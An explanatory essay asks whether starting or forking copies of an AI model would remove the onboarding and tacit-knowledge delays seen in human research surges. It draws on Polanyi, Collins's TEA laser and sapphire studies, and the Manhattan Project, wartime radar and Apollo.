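# Whether Copying AI Systems Removes the Onboarding and Tacit-Knowledge Delays of Human Research Surges

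## What newcomers must learn and what an AI copy already has

A research surge is a rapid, deliberate increase in the number of people or AI systems working on a research problem. The Manhattan Project, wartime radar and the Apollo programme were all surges of people, and newcomers to a project need time before they can contribute much. Some observers expect AI to remove that delay, since anyone with enough computers can copy a model in moments. Others expect a new delay in its place, while each copy learns the practices of the laboratory that runs it.

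If a laboratory adds a hundred people, few can contribute to the project the next day, even if they know the subject well. They do not know where the data are, which instrument drifts or why last year's experiment failed, and they take up the time of colleagues who do. If the laboratory instead starts a hundred copies of an AI model, each copy can write code, explain the literature or propose an analysis within minutes. But it lacks the same information about the project as the new people do, unless someone has given it the relevant material to read.

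The onboarding lag is the time between the decision to add a worker and the point at which that worker is fully productive. It begins with recruitment, when the laboratory has to find suitable people, persuade them to join and wait for them to arrive. General training, such as a physics degree or ten years of programming, gives workers knowledge they can use in any laboratory. It adds to the lag only when trained people run short and the project has to teach beginners. The rest of the lag is spent acquiring local knowledge, which is what a worker must know about a particular laboratory or project's code, conventions, equipment and past failures. Universities don't teach this knowledge, and only some of it is in documents. The rest is in the memories, skills and habits of the staff.

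### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to stay upright but cannot say how, and who may cycle well while holding a false theory of it. Polanyi's explanation was that we know a thing either by attending to it or by relying on it to attend to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. We can usually say what we are attending to, but when we cannot say what we are relying on, our knowledge of it is tacit.

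Polanyi held that a skill cannot be fully put into words, and he answered two objections. The first is that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. Polanyi replied that the performer had the skill before the study, and that a learner who has drilled the fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them. The second is that people do teach skills to one another. On Polanyi's account, they succeed because an intelligent pupil discovers what the teacher could not tell. Laboratories and teaching hospitals depend on this kind of learning. A taxonomist needs many years of practice to class new insect specimens, and textbook symptoms are useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. Polanyi therefore stressed apprenticeship. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi’s Terminology* records his view that an apprentice who watches and imitates a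 master picks up even rules that the master does not explicitly know.

Polanyi later summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* notes that this could mean either that we cannot tell everything at any one time or that there are things we can never tell. The difference matters in practice to a laboratory with a hundred newcomers to brief. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins addresses this ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective, according to what prevents it from being told.

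Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it goes untold because someone is keeping it secret or because an expert does not realise that the newcomer needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". His best-known case is the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that British laboratories were trying to reproduce around 1970. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that the journals carried very good information but that everyone who worked from articles alone failed. A builder with only a circuit diagram would put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance too high. Builders who had visited a working laboratory copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode and kept the lead short.

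Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the two layouts could persist as rival traditions without anyone understanding inductance, although the inventor of the frame probably did. The explanation became widely known and appeared in print only later. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* asks whether the builders who merely copied the frame *knew* anything about the lead. If they did not, written briefings can convey even less than Collins's phrase suggests, because even a willing and thorough colleague could not have put the point in a handbook.

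Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Polanyi observed that a person who has learned to explore a cavity with a probe feels the contact at the probe's tip, although the pressure falls on the fingers, while someone who gropes blindfold with a stick for the first time feels only jerks against the hand. Collins holds that science can in principle make such knowledge explicit, and that a machine might then use the explicit version even though a human cannot. Polanyi gave a formula for cycling. To correct an angle of imbalance *α* at speed *v*, the rider should steer towards the side of the imbalance along a curve of radius *r*, where *r* ∝ *v*²/*α*. Nobody rides by that formula, but Collins suggested that a robot with faster reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the robot's success would reveal something about the task but nothing about how the human cyclist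 knows how to do it. The objection seems right as philosophy, but it matters less to a laboratory, which needs the measurement made whether or not the machine knows how to make it in the way a human does.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working there. For a 2014 study, Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. Its author was a physics professor, and one recipient called it professionally done, but the physicists still chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the pattern of authors and citations looked incestuous, and the paper belonged to an anti-relativity genre whose time had passed. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small, closed groups. Collins sees no way to make collective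 knowledge explicit by building on current understanding, though he does not rule out someone finding one.

Collins and Thorne conclude that language models, which learn from written text, currently have no route to this kind of knowledge. They allow that a model might happen to arrive at similar criteria through the statistics of written physics, and that speech could soon become an input. Even then, they think the model would need exposure in the right order. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists but still lacks the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that comes before the specialism. Their argument is largely about access, so better reasoning would not answer it, but recording a laboratory's meetings might partly do so.

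Some other scholars are more optimistic that machines can hold tacit knowledge or that people can make it explicit. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reviews Budding's argument that language models can hold tacit knowledge in a technical sense, as internal structure that shapes what a model does without the model stating it. The paper also describes a long dispute in management research. Nonaka and Takeuchi held that people can turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge through metaphors, analogies and models. Tsoukas replied that people can display it in dialogue but cannot convert it. Collins's classification suggests that each side may be right about different items, but the items are still hard to tell apart. Collins stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, so a newcomer whose laser will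 not fire cannot tell which kind is missing.

### What an AI instance consists of

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model. Because every instance has the same weights, a hundred instances have the same general training and the same gaps.

One instance differs from another in its working material, which has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text and other input that an instance can consider at one time. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to working memory and contrasts it with the text on which the model trained. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives one million tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude Fable 5.2. It equates 200,000 tokens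 with about 500 pages, so the larger window holds roughly 2,500 pages. That would fit a small laboratory's manuals and a fair amount of its code. Anthropic also warns that more context is not automatically better.

When a session ends, the weights are as they were before, and the next session starts without what the last one found out. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software tools.)

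One way around the problem is to use memory files, which are notes that an instance reads at the start of a session or writes for later sessions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, an instance can hand a task to a subagent (a helper instance), which can keep a lasting directory of notes on the code, past bugs and design decisions. Anthropic specifies that the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, whichever comes first, enter the subagent's context at the start. The subagent has to open the files itself to read anything more.

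People can write such notes too. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* likens a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts, to an onboarding guide for a new hire. An instance first sees only each skill's name and description. It reads the instructions if they look relevant, and further files if the task requires them, so the library can be far larger than the context window. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) reports that the company built skills because its agents had intelligence and capabilities but did not always have the expertise for real work, which is close to the distinction between general training and local knowledge.

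Notes hold only what their writer thought worth recording. In a summary of its work on agent memory, Anthropic observes that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The laser builder who never thought to mention the lead had a similar problem. Whether such notes can amount to continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, is a separate dispute.

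An instance also has whatever tools and documents its operators give it, such as file search, databases and the ability to run programs. It can use these to look up local knowledge as a new employee would, but much faster. However, it must read a document before it can use what the document says, and it cannot handle the equipment without a robot.

### Copying a model and duplicating a session

People use the word "copying" for two operations. One is starting another instance of a model from the same weights. The new instance has all the general training but, by default, none of the local knowledge. Claude Code's ordinary subagents work this way. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each one starts without the history of the conversation that launched it, and several can run in parallel.

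Duplicating a session also copies the working material. Anthropic defines a session as the accumulated conversation history, including the user's prompts and every tool call, tool result and response. Forking a session creates a new one that starts with a copy of that history and leaves the original unchanged. In the documentation's example, an agent has already analysed a program's login code. The user forks the session so that one branch can try a different login method while the other continues with the existing one, and neither has to read the code again. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, an open standard, also includes a command that copies a session, either in full or up to an earlier point.

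A laboratory could start one instance, have it read the code and records, let it run the tests and make its first mistakes, and then fork it 99 times. All hundred instances would share that introduction to the project, whereas an employer cannot duplicate an employee after a good first month. A fork may also carry more than a handover note would, because its history includes failed attempts and odd results that nobody would have written up. Some relational knowledge could be passed on this way without anyone having identified it, much as the short lead was passed on with the metal frame.

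A forked session carries over only what the original session came across, including any misunderstandings, and the copied history takes up room in every duplicate's context window. The histories diverge after the fork, so what one instance learns does not automatically reach the others. Forking also does not copy the project's files, and Anthropic warns that if a forked agent edits a file, every session working in the same directory sees the change. For moving work between machines, Anthropic's documentation describes collecting the results and decisions and putting them into the prompt of a fresh session as often more robust than transferring the session file. This is a written handover, so it loses whatever nobody thought to include.

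The table compares both operations on each part of the lag, and divides local knowledge by how fully people have put it into words.

| Part of the onboarding lag | Copying a model | Duplicating a session that has read the project's material |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Removed, given spare computing capacity | Removed, given spare computing capacity |
| General training | Removed, as far as the model's training reached | Removed, to the same extent |
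| Local knowledge in documents | Unchanged: each copy has to read them | Reduced: each duplicate has what the original read |
| Local knowledge, relational | Unchanged | Reduced, if the original came across it |
| Local knowledge, somatic | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Local knowledge, collective | Unknown | Unknown |

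## How fast the Manhattan Project, radar and Apollo absorbed new staff

Copying a model avoids the delays of recruitment and general training, but the time saved depends on how long those steps take with human researchers. The Manhattan Project, wartime radar and Apollo are well-documented research surges. If finding and training people held these projects back, a workforce that needed neither could have finished sooner, but it would still have had to wait if the main delay was in getting uranium, factories or rockets.

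The archives can show how quickly the projects found people, how they trained them and which shortages their managers complained about. Nobody has run a surge without an onboarding lag, so the archives can't show how fast one would go. All three projects also reached their goals, so they are a poor guide to surges that grew too fast and failed.

Evidence about craft skill is especially hard to find in the project's records. *Manhattan District History, Project Y, the Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) is the official account of the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Hawkins wrote in the preface that such work depends on accumulated experience and skill, which are tied to personality and which an official record has to leave out. He did not think the omission seriously distorted the account. *Manhattan District History, Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project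 Y* (Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, 1973) adds that people at the site settled many matters orally, and destroyed some records, to protect the secret. If the records contain no complaints about craft skill, that is therefore weak evidence that learning it took no time.

The table gives the growth of each workforce, with doubling times averaged over the period.

| Workforce | Early size | Later size | Average time to double |
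|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, all residents | About 1,500, mostly builders (January 1943) | About 8,200 (1945) | Nine months, for the working population alone |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | About 30 physicists (December 1940) | 3,897 employees (August 1945) | Eight months |
| NASA civil servants | About 10,000 (1960) | About 36,000 (1966) | A little over three years |
| NASA contractors' employees | 36,500 (1960) | 376,700 (1965) | Eighteen months |

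### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944. Most built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, that made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico, was tiny by comparison. Its planners had expected a scientific staff of only about a hundred.

The United States lost time before it began recruiting. The British had worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier, but according to *Industrializing a small field*, an essay on how research fields grow, the head of the American uranium committee put their report in his safe and told nobody. More researchers, human or artificial, would not have prevented this delay. The essay credits the breakthrough to Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, who won authority and money from President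 Roosevelt and then personally recruited a handful of senior academics to mobilise other physicists.

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit staff. Other war projects had already taken most of the available scientists, and many who wanted to come could not leave their jobs. Oppenheimer relied heavily on university groups that had been studying fast neutrons under his direction and that moved to New Mexico together. They brought their own equipment, including two electrostatic generators from Wisconsin and an accelerator from Illinois. A Princeton group went to Harvard to learn how to run its cyclotron, then took it apart and shipped it. Hawkins and colleagues judge that this equipment let work begin much earlier than it otherwise could have. The groups also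 brought their local knowledge of the machines, so nobody at Los Alamos had to learn them from scratch.

Even so, the first months were slow. The contractor had not finished the laboratory buildings, and technical supervisors could not enter some of them until the Army formally accepted them. Staff lived on ranches around Santa Fe and travelled to work along a poor road in cars that often broke down, so the working day was short and night work was impossible.

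In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theorist from Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley, gave the newcomers lectures that Hawkins and colleagues describe as "a kind of indoctrination course". Edward Condon, another physicist, wrote them up as 24 pages of notes, which became known as the *Los Alamos Primer*. Later recruits read the notes on arrival.

Serber explained how a bomb would work. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. When a nucleus splits, it releases between two and three neutrons on average, and each can split another nucleus. In a small sphere of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. At the critical radius, new neutrons just replace the ones that escape, and in a larger sphere the reaction grows exponentially. A surrounding shell of cheaper material, called a tamper, reflects some neutrons back and reduces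 the amount of uranium needed. The reaction stops once the metal has heated up and expanded enough that too many neutrons escape again. An expansion of a few centimetres is enough, so the energy has to come out within hundredths of a microsecond.

Serber estimated the critical mass inside a uranium tamper at 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 kilograms for plutonium. Both figures were about right, partly by luck, since he had guessed many of the inputs. He also identified quantities that nobody had measured well, above all the cross sections, which express how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus, bounce off it or be captured by it. In the second half of April, the staff and their consultants drew up a research programme to fill these gaps.

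The *Primer* recorded the laboratory's local knowledge. A trained physicist could absorb it in days, and an AI model could read it in seconds. But readers needed years of physics training to understand it, and it could not teach the skills that later took up much of the laboratory's effort, such as casting explosives and working plutonium metal. Nobody had those skills in April 1943. The first recruits developed the methods together, so they presumably had less catching up to do than someone who joined in 1945.

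The laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months, so, ignoring departures, about half the staff at any moment had arrived within the past nine months and about a fifth within the past three. Senior scientists were relatively easy to recruit, because the laboratory needed few of them and its members usually knew them already. Junior scientists and skilled technicians were much scarcer. Secrecy ruled out ordinary recruiting trips to universities, so from November 1943 the laboratory depended on two outsiders, a dean at Brown University and an official of the national register of scientists, to find young staff.

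The Army helped staff Los Alamos through the Special Engineer Detachment, which began there in October 1943. It let the laboratory keep employees who had been drafted and brought in soldiers with technical backgrounds, most of them straight from the Army's college training programme. By October 1945 the detachment had 1,823 men, according to Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory. Hawkins and colleagues report that 29 per cent of its members held degrees in May 1945, mostly in engineering, chemistry, physics or mathematics. The Army had in effect paid for their general training in advance. It was less successful at fitting them into the laboratory, because barracks duties clashed with the research groups' long, irregular hours and married soldiers could not bring their wives.

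Pay and housing gave the personnel office more trouble than training did. The laboratory waited until February 1944 for approval of a salary policy it had proposed in June 1943, and Hawkins and colleagues call salary policy its greatest single personnel difficulty. They describe housing as a "constant drag" on efforts to get and keep staff. In the summers of 1943 and 1944, the laboratory had to lodge people at a canyon fourteen miles away. AI copies would not need housing, but a shortage of computers or electricity could limit a surge in a similar way.

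The few passages that deal directly with absorbing new people suggest that local knowledge mattered. When the laboratory gave up its design for a plutonium gun in the summer of 1944, Hawkins and colleagues say, the implosion programme "readily absorbed" the chemists and physicists who had been working on it. These people already knew the laboratory. That autumn Oppenheimer brought in a rocket group from the California Institute of Technology that had its own workshops and long experience in weapons engineering. But by the spring of 1945 the two sites agreed that they did not understand each other's responsibilities and were exchanging too little information, so they opened a liaison office and set up regular flights. Rapid growth also made safety worse, because the laboratory's Health Group could no longer keep in personal contact with everyone doing technical work and its records of radiation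 doses became less accurate.

Oak Ridge needed far more people and gave most of them far less training. The Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the project, recorded in its own history that it recruited for almost every occupation, from common labourers to Nobel laureates. Universities and companies supplied scientists under contract, while paid recruiters toured the country to find plant operators and labourers. The District had top priority for labour, so the federal employment service had to send it suitable applicants before offering them any other job. When electricians still ran short, the District borrowed them from other employers for ninety days at a time.

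One of the Oak Ridge plants, Y-12, employed about 22,000 people in 1945. Its machines, called calutrons, sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which separated the lighter uranium-235 by bending it along a slightly tighter curve. Tennessee Eastman, which operated the plant, hired many young women with only a high-school education. It taught them to watch the meters on a control panel and turn knobs to keep the readings in range, without telling them what the machines were for.

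A popular story that these women outproduced scientists with doctorates comes from *The Road to Trinity*, the 1987 memoir of Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge of the Manhattan District. Nichols recalled comparing production figures and telling Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the calutron, that the young operators were doing better than Lawrence's own PhDs. The two men agreed to a production race, and Lawrence lost. Nichols explained that the operators followed their training, while the scientists could not resist investigating every small movement of the dials.

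This story is weak evidence that expertise counts for little, though people sometimes use it that way. It is one man's recollection, published more than forty years later. Lawrence's scientists had also run the calutrons to remove the faults before the operators took over. If the race went as Nichols remembered, beginners can do a job very well once experts have reduced it to a routine, but most of the researchers at Los Alamos had no routine to follow.

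The equipment at Y-12 caused worse delays than the operators did. When the first large group of calutrons started up in late 1943, the magnets pulled the heavy vacuum tanks out of line and the coils shorted. The magnets had to go back to the manufacturer, and useful production began only in early 1944. At Hanford, the first full-scale reactor lost power soon after it started in September 1944, because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. Engineers restored power by loading uranium into extra channels the builders had included as a precaution.

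These delays mattered because Los Alamos had to have a bomb ready by the time there was enough nuclear explosive to put in it, but any onboarding that finished before then did not delay the weapon. The uranium bomb was complete by May 1945 except for its uranium, and the last uranium parts were ready only in late July. Faster hiring at Los Alamos would not have brought that date forward.

For the plutonium bomb, the design and the material were ready at closer to the same time. Hanford's plutonium began to arrive in large quantities in April 1945, and the laboratory hoped to test a bomb on 4 July. Late moulds for the explosive lenses, which focus the blast inwards, helped to delay the test until 16 July, and plutonium was also scarce. The test came only 28 months after the first scientists arrived, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. A laboratory with no onboarding lag might have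 solved the implosion problem sooner, but it would still have had little plutonium to test before the spring of 1945.

Staff shortages caused some of the material shortages. In May 1945 Oppenheimer called a meeting about late deliveries. One of the main causes was that the purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago had no more buyers than in January 1944, though orders had risen greatly. AI copies could plausibly have done much of that purchasing work. But they could not have replaced the borrowed electricians, and a shortage of construction workers delays a plant just as a shortage of steel does.

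### Radar

The American microwave radar programme started very quickly, largely because its recruits already had most of the general training they needed. Britain also helped a great deal. In September 1940 a British mission brought the cavity magnetron, which generated kilowatts of power at a wavelength of ten centimetres, while the best American tube for that wavelength produced about one watt. The short wavelength allowed a radar to use a narrow beam and an antenna small enough for an aircraft.

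The mission also brought drawings, but they did not match the magnetron. Edward Bowen, the mission's radar scientist, later recalled that the drawings showed six cavities, whereas engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories found eight when they X-rayed the device. The engineers copied the device rather than the drawings. Anyone working from the drawings alone would have missed the difference, much as happened later with the TEA laser.

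To exploit the magnetron, the government set up the Radiation Laboratory, or Rad Lab, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Ernest Lawrence recruited physicists who had built particle accelerators before the war, most of whom he knew personally. They had no experience of radar, but they knew many of the techniques because accelerators need powerful high-frequency electronics. At the end of October 1940, about 600 scientists came to Boston for a nuclear physics conference. Two dozen recruits promised to keep the new laboratory secret and then heard about it over lunch there.

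The laboratory held its first group meeting on 11 November 1940 and had about 30 physicists by mid-December. On 4 January 1941, less than eight weeks after the first meeting and two days ahead of their own deadline, they switched on a radar on the roof of an MIT building and received echoes from the Boston skyline. Within another week they had a single-antenna version, which an aircraft would need, and in March they flew a set that detected ships and surfaced submarines.

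This is the best evidence among the three projects that people with suitable general training can become productive in weeks. But the physicists had some advantages that later recruits lacked. Bowen was there to advise them. They were building the first American microwave radar, so they had no large body of code, records or equipment to learn before they could contribute. They also didn't have to invent radar. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, an official American report from 1945, describes years of work by the Navy and the Army on using radio pulses to detect aircraft. At the Naval Research Laboratory, Leo Young proposed a pulse radar in late 1933, and a practical set went to sea in December 1938. That laboratory had only a handful of scientists on the problem, no magnetron and at first very little money, so those five years don't show how long training takes.

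Good recruits were so scarce that one surge could slow another. When Los Alamos opened, it took Robert Bacher and Hans Bethe from the Rad Lab. Isidor Rabi, who led the Rad Lab's research, agreed only to consult for Los Alamos. Edwin McMillan also worked on both projects in turn. A company with enough computers doesn't have to choose which project gets a model, because it can run copies on both.

According to the American Institute of Physics, the Rad Lab grew from 30 physicists to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, of whom fewer than a third (1,189) were scientists and engineers. It drew its research staff from 69 academic institutions and from fields as distant as music and anthropology, though physicists remained in charge. As the draft took male technicians and draughtsmen, the laboratory trained women for those jobs. Keeping staff also took effort from the managers who were meant to be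 running the research. In the spring of 1944 the draft authorities in Massachusetts demanded fifty of the laboratory's men, and the president of MIT protested that his most effective colleagues were worrying mostly about the draft. Bush had to intervene to keep the men.

Turning a radar prototype into a factory product took much longer than building the prototype. On 31 May 1941 the Rad Lab showed on its roof that a radar could lock on to an aircraft and follow it automatically. The resulting anti-aircraft radar, the SCR-584, reached the Anzio beachhead in Italy in February 1944. The Army first had to test and approve the set, and companies had to learn to make it. Copying a prototype's physical design did not necessarily reproduce its performance, so engineers often had to redesign the set for production. One supplier of microwave parts had made car locks before. The Rad Lab had to teach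 such firms about microwaves and often help them work out how to manufacture the parts.

The laboratory dealt with some of this delay by making small batches of radar sets itself and sending them straight to the armed forces, with scientists who knew how to install and adjust them. From September 1943 it kept a branch in England for this purpose. *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (DuBridge, 1946) describes the effort as an unusually broad collaboration with British, military and industrial laboratories. DuBridge was the Rad Lab's director and had reason to praise it, but his account fits the production record. The number of firms that could make radar would not have doubled if the laboratory had doubled its physicists in Cambridge.

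Training was a bigger burden for the armed forces, which needed people to operate and repair the new equipment. The Harvard Crimson (1943) told naval trainees that even a graduate radio engineer needed eight months of special training to be ready to start. By contrast, the accelerator physicists had a radar working within two months. But the two groups had different jobs. The physicists could learn as they built and ask one another for help, while a naval officer might have to keep a complicated set running at sea without help.

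The schools grew as quickly as the laboratories. No. 31 Radio School in Ontario opened in July 1941 and was ready in August for a first class of 133 Americans, four months before the United States entered the war, according to Renard's history of the school. Harvard's engineering school enrolled 4,230 officers in a single academic year, most of them for training based on radar, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Officers' Training Has Stressed Radar Work*. MIT's Radar School was separate from the Rad Lab. According to ETHW's *Reflections on an Extraordinary Educational Venture*, a first-hand account of the MIT school, the Army's course emphasised basic principles, while the Navy's concentrated on the Navy's own sets. The Navy taught something closer to local knowledge, which is useful immediately but loses value when the equipment changes.

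Even the schools needed radar sets to teach with. The Army's Signal Corps built eighteen early sets by hand in 1940 and 1941, partly so that troops could train while factories prepared for mass production. Without them, trainees would have had only books and lectures until the factory-made sets arrived.

### Apollo

Apollo drew on a larger labour market in peacetime, and most of its workers never joined NASA. President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961. NASA's own staff rose from about 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while its contractors' workforce grew tenfold. *Apollo: A Retrospective Analysis* (1994), by the historian Roger Launius, is the source for these figures and the table above. The main contractors were established aircraft and electronics companies, which could move engineers from other programmes along with the managers and workshops the engineers already knew.

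NASA also took in whole teams. In 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Avro Arrow, an advanced fighter, and about 25 of Avro's engineers soon joined the small NASA group that was preparing to put an American into space. In 1960 the Army transferred Wernher von Braun's rocket organisation in Alabama, with more than 4,000 people, to NASA, where it developed the Saturn V rocket that launched the Moon missions. A team that moves as a unit keeps its shared working habits and unwritten knowledge, much as a forked AI session keeps its history. NASA could take in these teams only because they already existed and had become available.

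By 1963 NASA had many engineers but too few people who had managed a project as large as Apollo. George Mueller took over human spaceflight that year, after working at a company that had helped run the Air Force's missile programmes. He asked the Air Force for Samuel Phillips, the general in charge of the Minuteman missile, and Phillips brought other officers with him. They introduced configuration management, a system in which nobody may alter a part until everyone whose work depends on it has assessed the change. NASA issued a manual for the system in 1964, closely modelled on the Air Force's, but it still wanted people who had used the system.

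Mueller also changed how NASA tested the Saturn V. Von Braun's engineers had planned to fly the first stage with dummy upper stages and then add the working stages one at a time. Mueller insisted on flying the complete rocket from the start, as the Air Force had done with Minuteman. The first flight, in November 1967, succeeded. This approach made several test launches unnecessary and probably helped the schedule more than extra engineers could have.

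In late 1965 Phillips led a review of North American Aviation, a contractor that was behind schedule on both the Apollo spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V. His team concluded that the company had too many people and could do the work better with fewer. The team blamed the delays on poor management and unsolved technical problems. The contractors' workforce was at its peak by then, so the delays were not caused by a failure to recruit.

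NASA could learn some of what it needed to know only through practice. Project Gemini, a series of flights with a two-person spacecraft, was designed to provide that practice, and ten crews flew between March 1965 and November 1966. On Gemini 4, James McDivitt tried to fly up to a spent rocket stage by pointing at it and firing the thrusters. But thrusting towards an object ahead lifts the spacecraft into a higher, slower orbit, so it falls behind. Mission planners knew the theory, but neither they nor the crew had worked out how to apply it in flight. Six months later, after much more preparation, Gemini 6A came within a few feet of Gemini 7.

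Spacewalks were harder than NASA had expected. In June 1966 Eugene Cernan struggled to hold himself in place outside Gemini 9A, became exhausted and had to stop when his visor fogged over. Before the last Gemini flight, Buzz Aldrin rehearsed underwater, where a body floats much as it does in orbit, and NASA fitted the spacecraft with better handholds and foot restraints. Aldrin completed his tasks without much trouble. Astronauts could now learn to work in space by training on the ground, but NASA had needed several difficult flights to find out what the training should cover.

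The flight controllers in Houston practised on simulated missions, in which instructors fed false data to their consoles. In a simulation shortly before Apollo 11, the instructors set off a computer alarm that the controllers didn't recognise, and the young guidance officer, Steve Bales, called off the landing. The instructors told him afterwards that he could have continued. Gene Kranz, the flight director, ordered the team to work out the right response to every such alarm, and Jack Garman, a computer specialist, wrote out a list. During the real landing, on 20 July 1969, similar alarms sounded. Garman and Bales recognised them and told the crew to go on. The engineers who wrote the software had already understood the alarms, but the controllers' need to know about them became clear only after the failed simulation.

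Much of this practice took place while the contractors were still building Apollo, so it added less to the schedule than its length suggests. Hardware problems caused the most visible delays. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and more than twenty months passed before a crew flew in the redesigned spacecraft. The lunar module was also late, which is one reason NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon without one in December 1968. The contractors' workforce had peaked in 1965 and NASA's a year or so later, so both were shrinking while engineers finished, tested and repaired the hardware for the landing.

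## Field studies of how laboratory craft is passed on

The official histories of the wartime laboratories and Apollo contain little about craft skill. Better evidence comes from sociologists who visited laboratories and asked how people had learned to do difficult experiments. They mostly chose cases in which one laboratory had made an apparatus work and others were trying to reproduce it. An AI copy could read the same published papers as those other laboratories, but it would lack anything they could learn only by sending someone to watch.

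### Building a TEA laser

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 but kept it secret for two years. The laser was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He asked at each one for the names of others. He then checked his list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looking through grant applications and searching for papers that cited the original articles, but found no other laboratories. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

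Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins counted twelve transfers of useful knowledge between laboratories, four of which involved someone working at the other laboratory for a while. One visit was often not enough, and builders who failed after returning home had to visit again or telephone. People twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

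Rivalry explains part of the delay. Collins wrote in 1974 that the early articles were meant to claim priority and little else, though he later praised the information in the journals. Some builders thought the early articles would have been more misleading than helpful. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always gives enough to prove you have done the work but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. When Collins told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first did not try to contact the second. A company's AI copies have no grants or reputations to protect from one another, so this part of the delay should largely disappear inside the company.

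Friendlier laboratories would still have had trouble, because the experts did not fully understand the laser themselves. One expert had four contradictory theories of how it worked. The laboratory that supplied the design for one version gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British laboratory found them impossibly difficult to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these lasers worked. Collins estimated that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The builders who failed had the equations but did not know how far they could safely depart from them. An AI copy with the same equations would have had the same problem until it tried cruder electrodes or learned that they had worked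 elsewhere.

Teaching others also slowed the experts' own work. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that demands for conference appearances and lectures had halted his development work for a year, in which he reckoned he travelled 86,000 miles. The British defence laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as enquiries piled up.

### Measuring sapphire

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) follows a later case more closely. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an exceptionally long time once set ringing. Physicists express this as a quality factor, *Q* = π*fτ*, where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* is the time it takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its starting size. The Russians reported values up to 4 × 10⁸, which makes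 *τ* about 53 minutes for a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷, or less than seven minutes at that frequency. The builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a high *Q* to reduce noise, so it mattered to them whether the Russian values were right.

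To measure *Q*, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to record how the vibration dies away. This is easy to describe but hard to do well, because energy leaks out through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak makes *Q* look lower than it is.

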